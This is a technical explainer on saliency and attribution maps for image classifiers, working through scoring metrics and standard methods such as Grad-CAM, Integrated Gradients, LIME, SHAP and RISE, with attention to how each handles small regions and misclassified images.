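# Attribution maps for image classifiers and the explanation of wrong predictions

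## What an attribution map claims, and how a wrong prediction changes the question

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. The list might be 200 species of bird, or the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network learns from examples, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular label by reading its millions of internal numbers. An attribution map, or saliency map, is an attempt to supply that reason for a single image. It scores each pixel, or each larger region, by how much it matters to one output of the network. Viewers usually see the map as a heat map laid over the photograph.

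People make these maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object or on its surroundings, and to find out why it mislabeled an image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, began from two complaints about the maps then in use: they are inaccurate where the region that matters is small, and they explain wrong predictions poorly. The second problem is partly technical, but part of it arises before any technique is chosen, because "why this answer?" can mean more than one question when the answer is wrong.

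### Scores, probabilities and the target class

A classifier does not produce its label directly. It first computes one number for every class c on its list, the class score S(c), which the literature also calls a logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(c) = exp S(c) / [exp S(1) + exp S(2) + … + exp S(K)]

where K is the number of classes. The class with the highest probability becomes the prediction.

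An attribution map explains one of these numbers, so whoever makes a map must first pick a class. This target class need not be the predicted one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built their map for a chosen class from the derivative of S(c) with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in that pixel. Choosing a different class produces a different map for the same photograph.

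It also matters whether the map explains the score or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score when they generated images typical of a class, since a probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Suppose a classifier with only two classes gives a bird a score of 2.0 for its true species and 2.6 for the other. The softmax then gives the true species a probability of 0.35, and the prediction is wrong. If blacking out the background leaves the true species' score at 2.0 but lowers the other to 0.6, the true species' probability rises to 0.80. A map of the probability would mark the background as harmful to the true class, a map of the score would mark it as irrelevant, and both would be correct. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes the same distinction for methods that trace an output back through the network, where starting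 from the softmax probability gives a map that weighs the target against the other classes, but starting from the raw score does not.

White-box methods need access to the network's gradients, intermediate activations or weights. A black-box method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Typically it masks part of the image (replaces it with a neutral value such as black), runs the classifier again and records how the output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) does this with many random masks. Its procedure doesn't have to be adapted to the network's design, but it requires many runs for every image.

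### Faithful maps and plausible ones

A map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the classifier actually depends on, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. Either property can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language-processing programs in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies unchanged to images. The worst case they describe is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a program predicted that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the program's actual reasoning.

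*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, requires a map to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Probably no map of a large network meets this strict standard. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this, since an explanation simplifies and so must lose information. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary between tasks or inputs.

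Checking whether a map falls on the object tests its plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relied on the road, a faithful map marks the road, but a comparison with a box drawn around the car counts this as a mistake. A map can also fall on the object and be unfaithful. A second paper titled *Less is More*, by Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), presents LiMA, the successor to the 2024 method (SMDL for short). In one of its test images, an established method's map marked a clownfish, but revealing the marked regions one after another did not raise the model's response to "clownfish". LiMA marked the fish and some of the surrounding background, and the model recognised the category better from those regions.

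The temptation is stronger when the prediction is wrong. Someone looking at a misclassified bird can see where the bird is, and will find a map that highlights the bird more convincing than one that highlights the branch behind it, even if the branch misled the classifier. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to avoid human-provided correct answers. They argue that a method should be able to explain incorrect predictions just as it explains correct ones.

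Making attribution maps more plausible does not necessarily make them more faithful, or the reverse. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments on networks trained with guidance about the right evidence, in a setting with a deliberate shortcut. Some kinds of guidance improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. One kind made the networks more robust to a change in the shortcut, while the measured faithfulness of the maps fell. A map can also be faithful when the classifier relies on the wrong evidence, so faithfulness does not show that the classifier is sound.

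### Sufficiency and necessity

Take a photograph of a bird and cut it into three regions of equal area: the head H, the wing W and the background B. Run the classifier on every combination of regions, with the rest masked, and note the probability of the bird's true species. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic small.)

| Regions shown | Regions masked | Probability of the true class |
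|---|---|---|
| none | H, W, B | 0 |
| H | W, B | 0.40 |
| W | H, B | 0.30 |
| B | H, W | 0.05 |
| H, W | B | 0.80 |
| H, B | W | 0.25 |
| W, B | H | 0.20 |
| H, W, B | none | 0.35 |

On the whole image the true species reaches only 0.35, some other species gets more, and the classifier is wrong.

A set of regions is sufficient if showing it alone gives a high score for the target class, and necessary if removing it from the full image lowers that score. Here the target is the true class, and the head and wing together are both sufficient and necessary. Alone they give a probability of 0.80, and removing them lowers the probability from 0.35 to 0.05. The background is neither, since it gives 0.05 alone and removing it raises the probability from 0.35 to 0.80. It is therefore evidence against the true class.

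A region can be sufficient without being necessary. If a photograph shows two birds of the same species, either bird may be sufficient, and then neither is necessary, because the other remains when one is masked. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, a paper on faster searches over regions, therefore say that an important region should both support the response when it is present and affect it when it is absent.

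Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, replace "high" and "lowers" with exact conditions on the label. A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that reproduces the classifier's original label when all other pixels are masked. A necessary explanation is a set that changes the label when it alone is masked. Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset would do the same. A complete explanation is a set that reproduces the label when everything else is masked and changes the label when it is masked itself.

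Keeping the label is a weak requirement, however, because the confidence can still drop sharply. ResNet50, a widely used network, recognised a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60. A very small set of its pixels was enough to produce the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger, complete set reached 0.757, more than the whole photograph. A table in which two regions score higher than all three is therefore realistic. Real classifiers are not monotonic, meaning that showing them more of an image can spoil a correct label. In another example from Kelly and Chockler, a scattering of pixels is enough for the label "ladybug", adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to a young newt, and the full photograph is labelled a ladybug again.

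### Two questions about one error

Those exact definitions all refer to the label that the classifier gave, which is the natural target when it is right. A misclassified image has two possible targets. A map for the wrong class should show what supported the wrong answer, and a map for the true class should show what evidence for the right answer was present but unused.

Petsiuk and colleagues show how much the maps for two classes can differ on the same image. ResNet50 predicted a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep and the map for "cow" highlighted a black one, perhaps because black sheep were scarce in the training data. In a photograph of two birds, the network gave "person" a probability of 39%. The map for "bird" would not reveal that most of the support for "person" came from the bird on the left.

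The three-region table has the same limit because it covers only the true species. When the background is added to the head and the wing, the true species loses 0.45, which must go to other classes, but the table does not show which ones. It also does not show whether the wrong species draws its support from the background alone or from the background and the wing together. To find that out, someone has to run the eight combinations again and record the output for the wrong species.

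A map for the wrong class likewise gives no information about the true class. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, computed small sets of pixels sufficient for the predicted label, whether or not it was correct, on 15 ImageNet classifiers. The best of these classifiers all labelled a grey fox "hyena". The pixels sufficient for "hyena" clustered on the middle and rear of the body and left out the tail, whose black stripe and tip would let a person recognise a fox. These pixels help explain the "hyena" label, but only a map computed for "grey fox" could show whether the tail carried any weight for that label inside these networks. The size of the set is also a weak sign of error. Across 500 labelled images per classifier, the sets for wrong predictions were larger by about 2.6% of the image area, a statistically significant difference whose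 practical value Kelly and colleagues doubt.

Masking the pixels that support a wrong answer moves the next class in line to the top, and that class may or may not be the true one. Kelly and Chockler describe a photograph that MobileNet, a small network, mislabelled as "ox" with a confidence of 0.29. When they masked the complete set of pixels for "ox", the label changed to "moped", with a confidence of 0.13.

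The maps for the predicted class and the true class sometimes highlight the same region. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies tree species from photographs of bark. On its misclassified images, the maps for the predicted and true species highlighted the same patch of bark. Over all 88 errors, the classifier gave the wrong species a mean probability of 0.55 and the true species 0.20, and the true species often ranked second. The classifier relied on the right region but failed to distinguish two similar barks, so comparing the two maps does not explain the error.

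A map of the difference between the two class scores helps there. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) changes the question from "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?". *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) makes the target a single number, the score of one class minus the score of another. For the two-species bird above, the true species' score minus the wrong species' score is −0.6 on the whole image and +1.4 with the background masked. A region that supports both species equally cancels out, however bright it is on either species' map. Most tests of maps do not cover this question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, found that existing measures concentrate on one class at a time, and saw no consensus on what the maps are for.

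SMDL and LiMA both take the true class as their target when explaining errors. The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues points out that even when an ordinary method is given the correct class, the regions it marks may also produce a strong response for the wrong class. SMDL therefore looks for the regions that give the true class the highest score, and the paper treats the remaining regions as the cause of the error. In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues more carefully speak of "model-level counterfactual evidence" and deny that the regions are formally identified causes. This reading seems better. In the three-region example, masking the background corrects the prediction (no other class can beat 0.80), so the background made a difference, but other regions may also have supported the wrong species.

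### Three scores, worked through

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two measures of a map that need no human judge and use only the order in which the map ranks the regions. The insertion score tests whether the top-ranked regions are sufficient for a high target-class probability. It starts with nothing shown and reveals the regions from most to least important. The score is the area under the curve of target-class probability against the share of the image revealed, and higher is better. The deletion score starts with the whole image and masks the regions in the same order, to test whether the top-ranked regions are necessary. If the map is good, the probability drops sharply early on, so a lower score is better.

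The trapezoid rule gives the area by averaging the probabilities before and after each step, multiplying each average by the share of the image that the step covers, and adding up the results. In the example, each step covers one third of the image.

A map that ranks the head first, then the wing, then the background gives the insertion curve 0, 0.40, 0.80, 0.35:

Insertion = ⅓ × [(0 + 0.40)/2 + (0.40 + 0.80)/2 + (0.80 + 0.35)/2] = ⅓ × (0.20 + 0.60 + 0.575) = 0.458

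Masking in the same order leaves first W and B, then B, then nothing, so the deletion curve is 0.35, 0.20, 0.05, 0:

Deletion = ⅓ × [(0.35 + 0.20)/2 + (0.20 + 0.05)/2 + (0.05 + 0)/2] = ⅓ × (0.275 + 0.125 + 0.025) = 0.142

Now take a worse map, with the order W, B, H. Its insertion curve is 0, 0.30, 0.20, 0.35:

Insertion = ⅓ × [(0 + 0.30)/2 + (0.30 + 0.20)/2 + (0.20 + 0.35)/2] = ⅓ × (0.15 + 0.25 + 0.275) = 0.225

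Its deletion curve is 0.35, 0.25, 0.40, 0, which gives 0.275.

For misclassified images, the SMDL paper added another measure, called the highest confidence, which is the highest target-class probability reached at any point as the regions appear in order. It is 0.80 for the order H, W, B and 0.35 for W, B, H, which reaches that value only when the whole image is back. Chen and colleagues also report the highest value within the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the image. With a limit of one third, H, W, B scores 0.40 and W, B, H scores 0.30.

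| Order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Highest confidence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, W, B | 0.458 | 0.142 | 0.80 |
| W, B, H | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.35 |

The highest confidence is the coarsest of these measures. The order W, H, B also reaches 0.80, although it starts with the weaker region, and only its insertion score of 0.425 ranks it below H, W, B. But the highest confidence directly shows whether some part of the image would have given the true class a high probability, which is the main question about unused evidence. The deletion score suits errors less well. The true class starts at 0.35 in the example, but on many misclassified images its probability starts close to zero and can hardly fall, so the LiMA paper leaves deletion out of its tests on errors.

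All three numbers are for a single target class. The 0.458 is for the true species, and the same order might score badly for the wrong one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists the choice between predicted and true class among the settings that affect such tests, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports insertion and deletion separately for each class. Smaller differences in method also change the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues reveal regions on a blurred copy of the image instead of a blank one. Gu and colleagues define the area as a sum of bars, each as high as the probability after its step, and by that formula the order H, W, B would get 0.517 instead of 0.458. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers compute them the same way.

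All these scores also depend on how a classifier responds to partly masked photographs, which look little like its training images, and researchers disagree about how unfair this makes the test. A separate difficulty is finding the best order. Three regions allow only six orders, so anyone can check by hand that H, W, B is the best on both insertion and deletion. LiMA normally cuts an image into 49 regions, which allow about 6 × 10⁶² orders, so a method has to search for a good order without checking each one.

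## How the standard methods make a map, and where small regions and errors defeat them

The standard methods score each pixel or region separately and sort the scores to get an order, instead of searching for one. Seven of these methods are common baselines. Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are white-box methods, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE and HSIC-Attribution are black-box methods. They date from 2013 to 2022, and researchers in 2026 still compare new methods against most of them.

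### Gradients at the pixels

Simonyan and colleagues started from a classifier so simple that nobody needs a method to explain it. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. The score of a deep network is not a weighted sum, but near one particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

S(c) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the derivative ∂S(c)/∂I at I₀

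One backward pass through the network yields w. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the map takes the largest of the three derivatives and ignores their signs:

M(i, j) = max over colours k of |w(i, j, k)|

Such a map can show a region as small as one pixel, but each value describes the effect of a tiny change to that pixel, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing an object. Without a sign, the value also cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. The bright pixels may cover only the most distinctive part of the object. When Simonyan and colleagues wanted whole outlines, they used the map only to seed a colour-based segmentation program, which filled in the rest.

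*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example where the gradient fails. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance, although setting x to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

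Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and brightens it gradually until it becomes the photograph x. It collects the derivatives along the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole output. The scores always add up to the difference between the network's output on the photograph and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

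This map also has one value per pixel, but with a black baseline the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, even if the network used that pixel. Integrated Gradients would therefore leave the darkest pixels blank on the black sheep that ResNet50 classified as a cow, or on the black-tipped tail of the grey fox labelled "hyena".

### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each number in a grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at that place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build their map from the last of these layers, where the patterns are closest to whole objects and object parts but still have a location. They first compute the derivative of the target-class score with respect to every number in the layer. Averaging these derivatives over each feature map Aᵏ, which has Z cells,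 gives it one weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S(c)/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The attribution map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes extended to objects of other classes. The calculation needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It produces a coarse grid, which the program then enlarges to the size of the photograph.

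The averaging step can make the map highlight the background more than a small object. Suppose that for one feature map the derivative is 4.9 in the single cell that contains the object, and zero in the other 48 cells. The weight is then 0.1. If the pattern has a strength of 2 on the object and 3 somewhere in the background, this feature map adds 0.2 to the object and 0.3 to the background, even though the score did not respond to the background cell. ResNet50 avoids this problem because it averages each feature map just before its final layer, which makes the derivative the same in every cell. The problem can still occur in VGG-16, an older network that Selvaraju and colleagues used for much of their work.

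Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps become much worse at distinguishing classes the closer the layer is to the input. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a pixel-level gradient map. The result is sharp enough to show the stripes on a cat, but the gradient map that supplies this detail is nearly identical for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph, so everything specific to the class still comes from the coarse grid.

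### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME replaces the classifier, in the neighbourhood of one image, with a linear model that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cut the image into superpixels. They grey out random selections of these, run the classifier on each altered image and record the target-class probability f(z), where zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey. They then choose the weights of a linear model g to minimise

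Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance between the altered image and the original, so the factor π makes similar images count more. To keep the result readable, LIME fits weights for only a limited number of superpixels, ten in the paper's image examples. These weights are the scores, and they can be positive or negative.

For the three-region bird from the previous section, if all eight combinations count equally, the best linear fit has a constant of 0.10 and weights of +0.31 for the head, +0.24 for the wing and −0.16 for the background. The signs and order of the weights are right, but the model predicts 0.65 for the head and wing together, where the classifier gave 0.80, and 0.49 for the whole image, where it gave 0.35. A linear model gives the background a fixed effect, but in the table the background adds 0.05 on its own and takes away 0.45 when the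 head and wing are both visible. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image, and they suggest reporting the quality of the fit with the map.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept the linear model but chose different weights for the samples, so that the fitted coefficients become Shapley values. These come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The Shapley value of a region is its marginal gain, averaged over all the orders in which the M regions could appear:

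φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

For the bird's head this is ⅓ × 0.40 + ⅙ × 0.50 + ⅙ × 0.20 + ⅓ × 0.15 = 0.30. The wing gets 0.225 and the background gets −0.175. The three values add up to 0.35, the probability on the whole image.

An exact calculation for 49 regions would need 2⁴⁹ runs of the classifier, or about 560 trillion. Kernel SHAP runs a sample of them and fits a regression in which a set with s visible regions has the weight

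π = (M − 1) / [(M choose s) × s × (M − s)]

This formula gives the most weight to images that are almost entirely hidden or almost entirely visible. With 49 regions, the sets that show exactly one region have a combined weight of 1, while those that show 24 have a combined weight of 0.08.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both divide up the whole output, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley calculation gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective". A map can therefore account for the whole output without settling which region mattered more.

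### RISE and HSIC-Attribution

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, draws a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, each with probability one half. It enlarges the grid smoothly until it is slightly bigger than the photograph, shifts it by a random number of pixels and crops it to size. The result is a mask M with soft edges. Multiplying the photograph by the mask darkens about half of it. After N such masks, 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, the score of pixel λ is

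score(λ) = [1 / (E[M] × N)] × Σ f(I ⊙ Mₙ) × Mₙ(λ)

where f is the target-class probability and E[M] the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many such methods into one framework, gives the plain reading: apart from the soft edges, a pixel's score is the average prediction over the masks that leave it visible.

For the bird, these averages are 0.45 for the head, 0.41 for the wing and 0.21 for the background. The order is right, but the background's score is positive even though the true species' average score is higher (0.375) when the background is hidden. RISE scores have no natural zero to separate supporting regions from harmful ones.

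HSIC-Attribution takes its name from the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, also hide random cells of a 7 by 7 grid, and then measure how far the output depends on whether a given cell was visible. For p masks they build two p by p tables. K records, for each pair of masks, whether the cell was in the same state in both, and L records how similar the two outputs were. With H as the matrix that subtracts averages, the cell's score is

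HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (p − 1)²

If hiding the cell makes no difference, the two tables are unrelated and the score is close to zero. The method needs only 764 or 1,536 masks. With 764, it took about one second per image, while RISE took more than eight.

It can also score pairs of cells, by computing the dependence for the pair and subtracting the two separate scores. In a photograph of a puma, the left and right whiskers scored 9.2 as a pair, while the highest-scoring single cell, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. An ordinary map would not show this, because it has only one number per cell. But Novello and colleagues chose their examples by hand, and they note that many images have no strong interactions.

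The HSIC score is a squared quantity, so it is never negative. In its simplest version, where L holds the product of the two outputs, the score is proportional to the square of the difference between the average output with the cell visible and with it hidden. For the bird, the squares are 0.098 for the head, 0.056 for the wing and 0.026 for the background. If the background had lowered the true species' output more than the wing raised it, the background would have ranked above the wing. Novello and colleagues use a more flexible L, which detects more kinds of dependence but still doesn't show whether a cell raises or lowers the output. This matters little when the photograph is correctly classified, since most influential cells support the predicted class. When the classifier is wrong, a map for the true class may rank the cells that lowered its output among the most important.

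### What becomes of a 16-pixel object

Classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. If the decisive object is 16 by 16 pixels, such as the beak of a distant bird, it covers 256 of the 50,176 pixels, or about half a percent of the image.

The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell of a Grad-CAM map corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels. The object fills a quarter of a cell if it lies entirely inside one, but with random placement this happens only 28% of the time. Otherwise it straddles two or four cells, and in the worst case it fills a sixteenth of each of four. Enlarging the map does not restore the detail. A single bright cell, smoothly enlarged, becomes a blob that fades out over 64 pixels. The part above half the maximum brightness covers about 630 pixels, two and a half times the area of the object. Even the blob's position is approximate, because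 each cell responds to a much wider part of the photograph than the square it covers. VGG-16 does better because its grid at this stage is 14 by 14, with cells of 16 by 16 pixels.

| Method and setting | Smallest unit | Share of the unit filled by the object, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients, Integrated Gradients | 1 pixel | – |
| Grad-CAM, 7 by 7 layer | 1,024 pixels | 25% |
| Grad-CAM, 14 by 14 layer | 256 pixels | 100% |
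| RISE and HSIC-Attribution, 7 by 7 grid | 1,024 pixels | 25% |
| LIME, 50 superpixels | about 1,000 pixels | about 25% |
| Kernel SHAP, 80 superpixels | about 630 pixels | about 40% |

RISE maps look finer than the table suggests because the random shifts give neighbouring pixels slightly different scores, but the shifts add little real detail. The way the masks are made implies a correlation of 0.72 between the mask values of two pixels 16 pixels apart in the same row, and of 0.25 at 32 pixels. RISE therefore darkens the object and its immediate surroundings mostly together and gives them nearly equal scores.

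Superpixels follow the edges in the picture, so the figures for LIME and Kernel SHAP are averages. A red beak against green leaves may get its own superpixel, which lets the method mark it exactly, but a brown beak against brown bark probably shares a superpixel with the bark, and more runs won't separate them. Some evidence doesn't correspond to any superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, which covers the whole image.

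Cutting the image more finely, the obvious remedy, makes each region harder to measure. With cells of 16 by 16 pixels, there are 196 scores to estimate instead of 49, and hiding one cell changes the output less. If the output varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.2, then with 4,000 masks the difference between a cell's average when visible and when hidden has a standard error of 0.006. A small cell that truly changes the average by 0.005 can't be reliably distinguished from noise, and halving the error takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues also used large cells because masking pixels independently can sharply alter a classifier's confidence through slight changes unrelated to the object.

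Random masks also have a less obvious bias against small sufficient sets. With 49 cells, each visible with probability one half, nearly every mask shows between 15 and 34 cells, and only about one in 52,000 shows ten or fewer. A RISE score therefore measures how much a region matters when about half the image is visible. If the head of a bird is enough on its own to classify the image, RISE almost never tests it alone.

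A poorly designed test can make coarse units look like an advantage. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which compares methods on vision transformers, reports that Kernel SHAP scored highest, with 96% hits, on a test of whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The paper attributes this result to ties. All the pixels in a superpixel share one score, so the whole top-ranked superpixel ties for first place, and a hit requires only one of its pixels to touch the object. The advantage disappeared when the test used one pixel drawn at random from the superpixel.

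### Finer maps for vision transformers

Many recent classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others. The common ViT-B/16 uses 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the example object could fill one exactly. Gradients can show detail smaller than a patch, but the patch borders then tend to appear in the map as a grid unrelated to the photograph.

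The methods that work best on these networks are mostly based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score back from the output layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. AttnLRP (2024) extends this rule to the attention steps, in which patches exchange information. DAVE (2026) removes the grid pattern, partly by averaging the maps of transformed copies of the image. *Playing the Network Backward* describes LRP as a game between two players who route the score back through the network, and uses this description to derive a setting that concentrates the score on the strongest routes.

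With that setting the maps became sharper. On 565 test photographs, a measure of how much of the map lies within the object's outline rose to 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. But in a test much like the deletion score, where lower is better, the sharp maps scored 7.5 and AttnLRP 6.4. A version tuned for this test reached 6.8, still behind AttnLRP. According to the paper, sharper routing can discard evidence outside the outline that the network did use. A finer map on a transformer therefore does not necessarily explain a small region better. Removing the grid pattern by averaging over 50 transformed copies also raised the time per image from 0.17 to 8.7 seconds.

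### Why a misclassified image is harder

All of these methods accept the true class as a target, so they can be used on wrong predictions. The first difficulty is that the true class starts with a weak response, which leaves little to measure for a method that works with probabilities. If the true class has a probability of 0.50, evidence that raises its score by 1 raises the probability to 0.73. If it starts at 0.01, the same evidence raises it to 0.027, a change about fourteen times smaller. Averages over random masks then depend on the few masks in which the true class happens to score high.

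Methods that use the raw score avoid this, but their maps can still mislead. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, which puts its score about 46 points below the score for "airliner". Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, and it does show that the network's last layer kept some trace of both animals. But a clear map for the true class does not mean that the class was close to winning, and neither map explains the "airliner" prediction.

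A second difficulty is that random masks may rarely produce the right combination of visible and hidden regions. On a correctly classified photograph, it may be enough for the right evidence to be visible, but on a misclassified one, the distracting evidence may also have to be hidden. Suppose the true species gets a high probability only if five particular regions are visible and three others are hidden. If each region is visible with probability one half, a random mask meets all eight conditions with probability 1/2⁸ = 1/256, so about 20 of 5,000 masks are informative. If only the five regions had to be visible, about 156 would be.

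Only twenty masks are informative, and averaging them with the others weakens their effect. Suppose the true species has a probability of 0.80 in the informative masks and 0.05 on average in the others. RISE then gives each of the five helpful regions a score of about 0.056, each of the three harmful ones 0.050, and each of the other 41 regions of a 7 by 7 grid about 0.053. If the output in the uninformative masks varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.1, about three of the 41 irrelevant regions will score above any given helpful one by chance. The map will look like noise, even though some set of regions would correct the prediction.

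In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues make the same objection to averaging: it can hide evidence that works only in combination, because the right regions rarely appear together or because different combinations push the output in opposite directions. They also looked for signs that such evidence is more common in errors. Using ImageBind, a large model that handles images and several other kinds of data, they revealed the regions of 1,000 correctly classified and 1,000 misclassified images one by one. Sudden drops of more than 0.5 in the target response were more frequent on the misclassified images. Chen and colleagues treat this as a hint, since one strong region acting alone can also cause a large change. The result fits the behaviour of the background in the three-region bird.

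LIME and Kernel SHAP can also fail to explain wrong predictions, because of how they weight partly masked images. LIME gives most weight to images that resemble the original, and the classifier scores the true class low on those. Kernel SHAP gives most weight to images that are nearly empty or nearly complete. A combination of regions that corrects the prediction may well show a quarter or half of the photograph, so it would count for little in either fit.

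The last difficulty would remain even with unlimited runs and no interactions at all, because two classes can draw on the same region. In another photograph, suppose each region adds a fixed amount to the raw score of the true species and to that of the wrong one (the numbers are again invented):

| Region | Adds to the true species | Adds to the wrong species | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.5 | 0.4 | +1.1 |
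| Wing | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Background | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Whole image | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

If these are the only two classes, the true species has a probability of 0.38, so the classifier predicts the wrong one. A perfectly accurate map of the true species' score ranks the head first and the wing second. Showing the head alone gives the true species a probability of 0.75, but adding the wing lowers it to 0.67. The wing is evidence for the true species but stronger evidence for the wrong one, and a map of only one class's score cannot penalise it for that. This problem with true-class maps led Chen and colleagues to SMDL.

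Even so, a standard map sometimes points to a plausible cause. Novello and colleagues describe a photograph in which YOLOv4, a program that finds and labels objects, labelled a zebra as a cat. The HSIC map for the detection highlighted a cat in the bottom right corner, but the map from a version of RISE for object detectors did not, even with many more masks. This is a single example, and they judged it by eye.

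### Contrastive maps

The last column of the table is a contrastive map, whose target is the difference between the two class scores. The head favours the true species. The background favours the wrong one, and so does the wing, slightly, even though it ranks second on the map for the true species.

Most of the standard methods can produce such a map without modification. Integrated Gradients is linear, as Sundararajan and colleagues require of any good attribution, which means that the map for a weighted sum of two outputs is the same weighted sum of their maps. Subtracting the wrong species' map from the true species' map therefore gives exactly the map of the score difference. The same holds for Shapley values and RISE. But the two maps must be in their original units. Software often rescales each heat map to its own maximum before displaying it, and subtracting two rescaled maps gives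 a meaningless result.

For Grad-CAM, the subtraction has to come before the final ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues allow any differentiable quantity as the target, so the target can be a score difference. Suppose the weighted sum at one place is −1 for the true species and −4 for the wrong one. Both ordinary maps show zero there, but the contrastive map shows 3, because that place counts against the wrong species much more than against the true one. HSIC-Attribution is not linear, so subtracting one of its maps from the other does not give the contrastive map, and the method has to measure the dependence on the score difference directly.

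Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a related map, called a counterfactual explanation, which reverses the sign of the derivatives in Grad-CAM to mark regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the target class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, this negative map for "cat" marks the dog. A negative map for the true class could help look for distracting regions in a misclassified image, but it would miss the background in the table above, because the map is computed from the true class's score and the background only raises the rival's score.

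c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability), an early contrastive method by Zhang and colleagues, passes probabilities down through the network from the chosen class. Petsiuk and colleagues compared results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects. With ResNet50, the peak of the map fell on the right object in 47% of cases for the ordinary version and 57% for the contrastive one. With VGG-16, the figures were 40% and 50%. Contrast evidently helps when an image contains several objects. But when Selvaraju and colleagues made c-MWP maps for classes that the network had predicted but the photograph did not contain, the maps highlighted arbitrary regions. The wrong class predicted for a misclassified image is usually absent from the photograph too.

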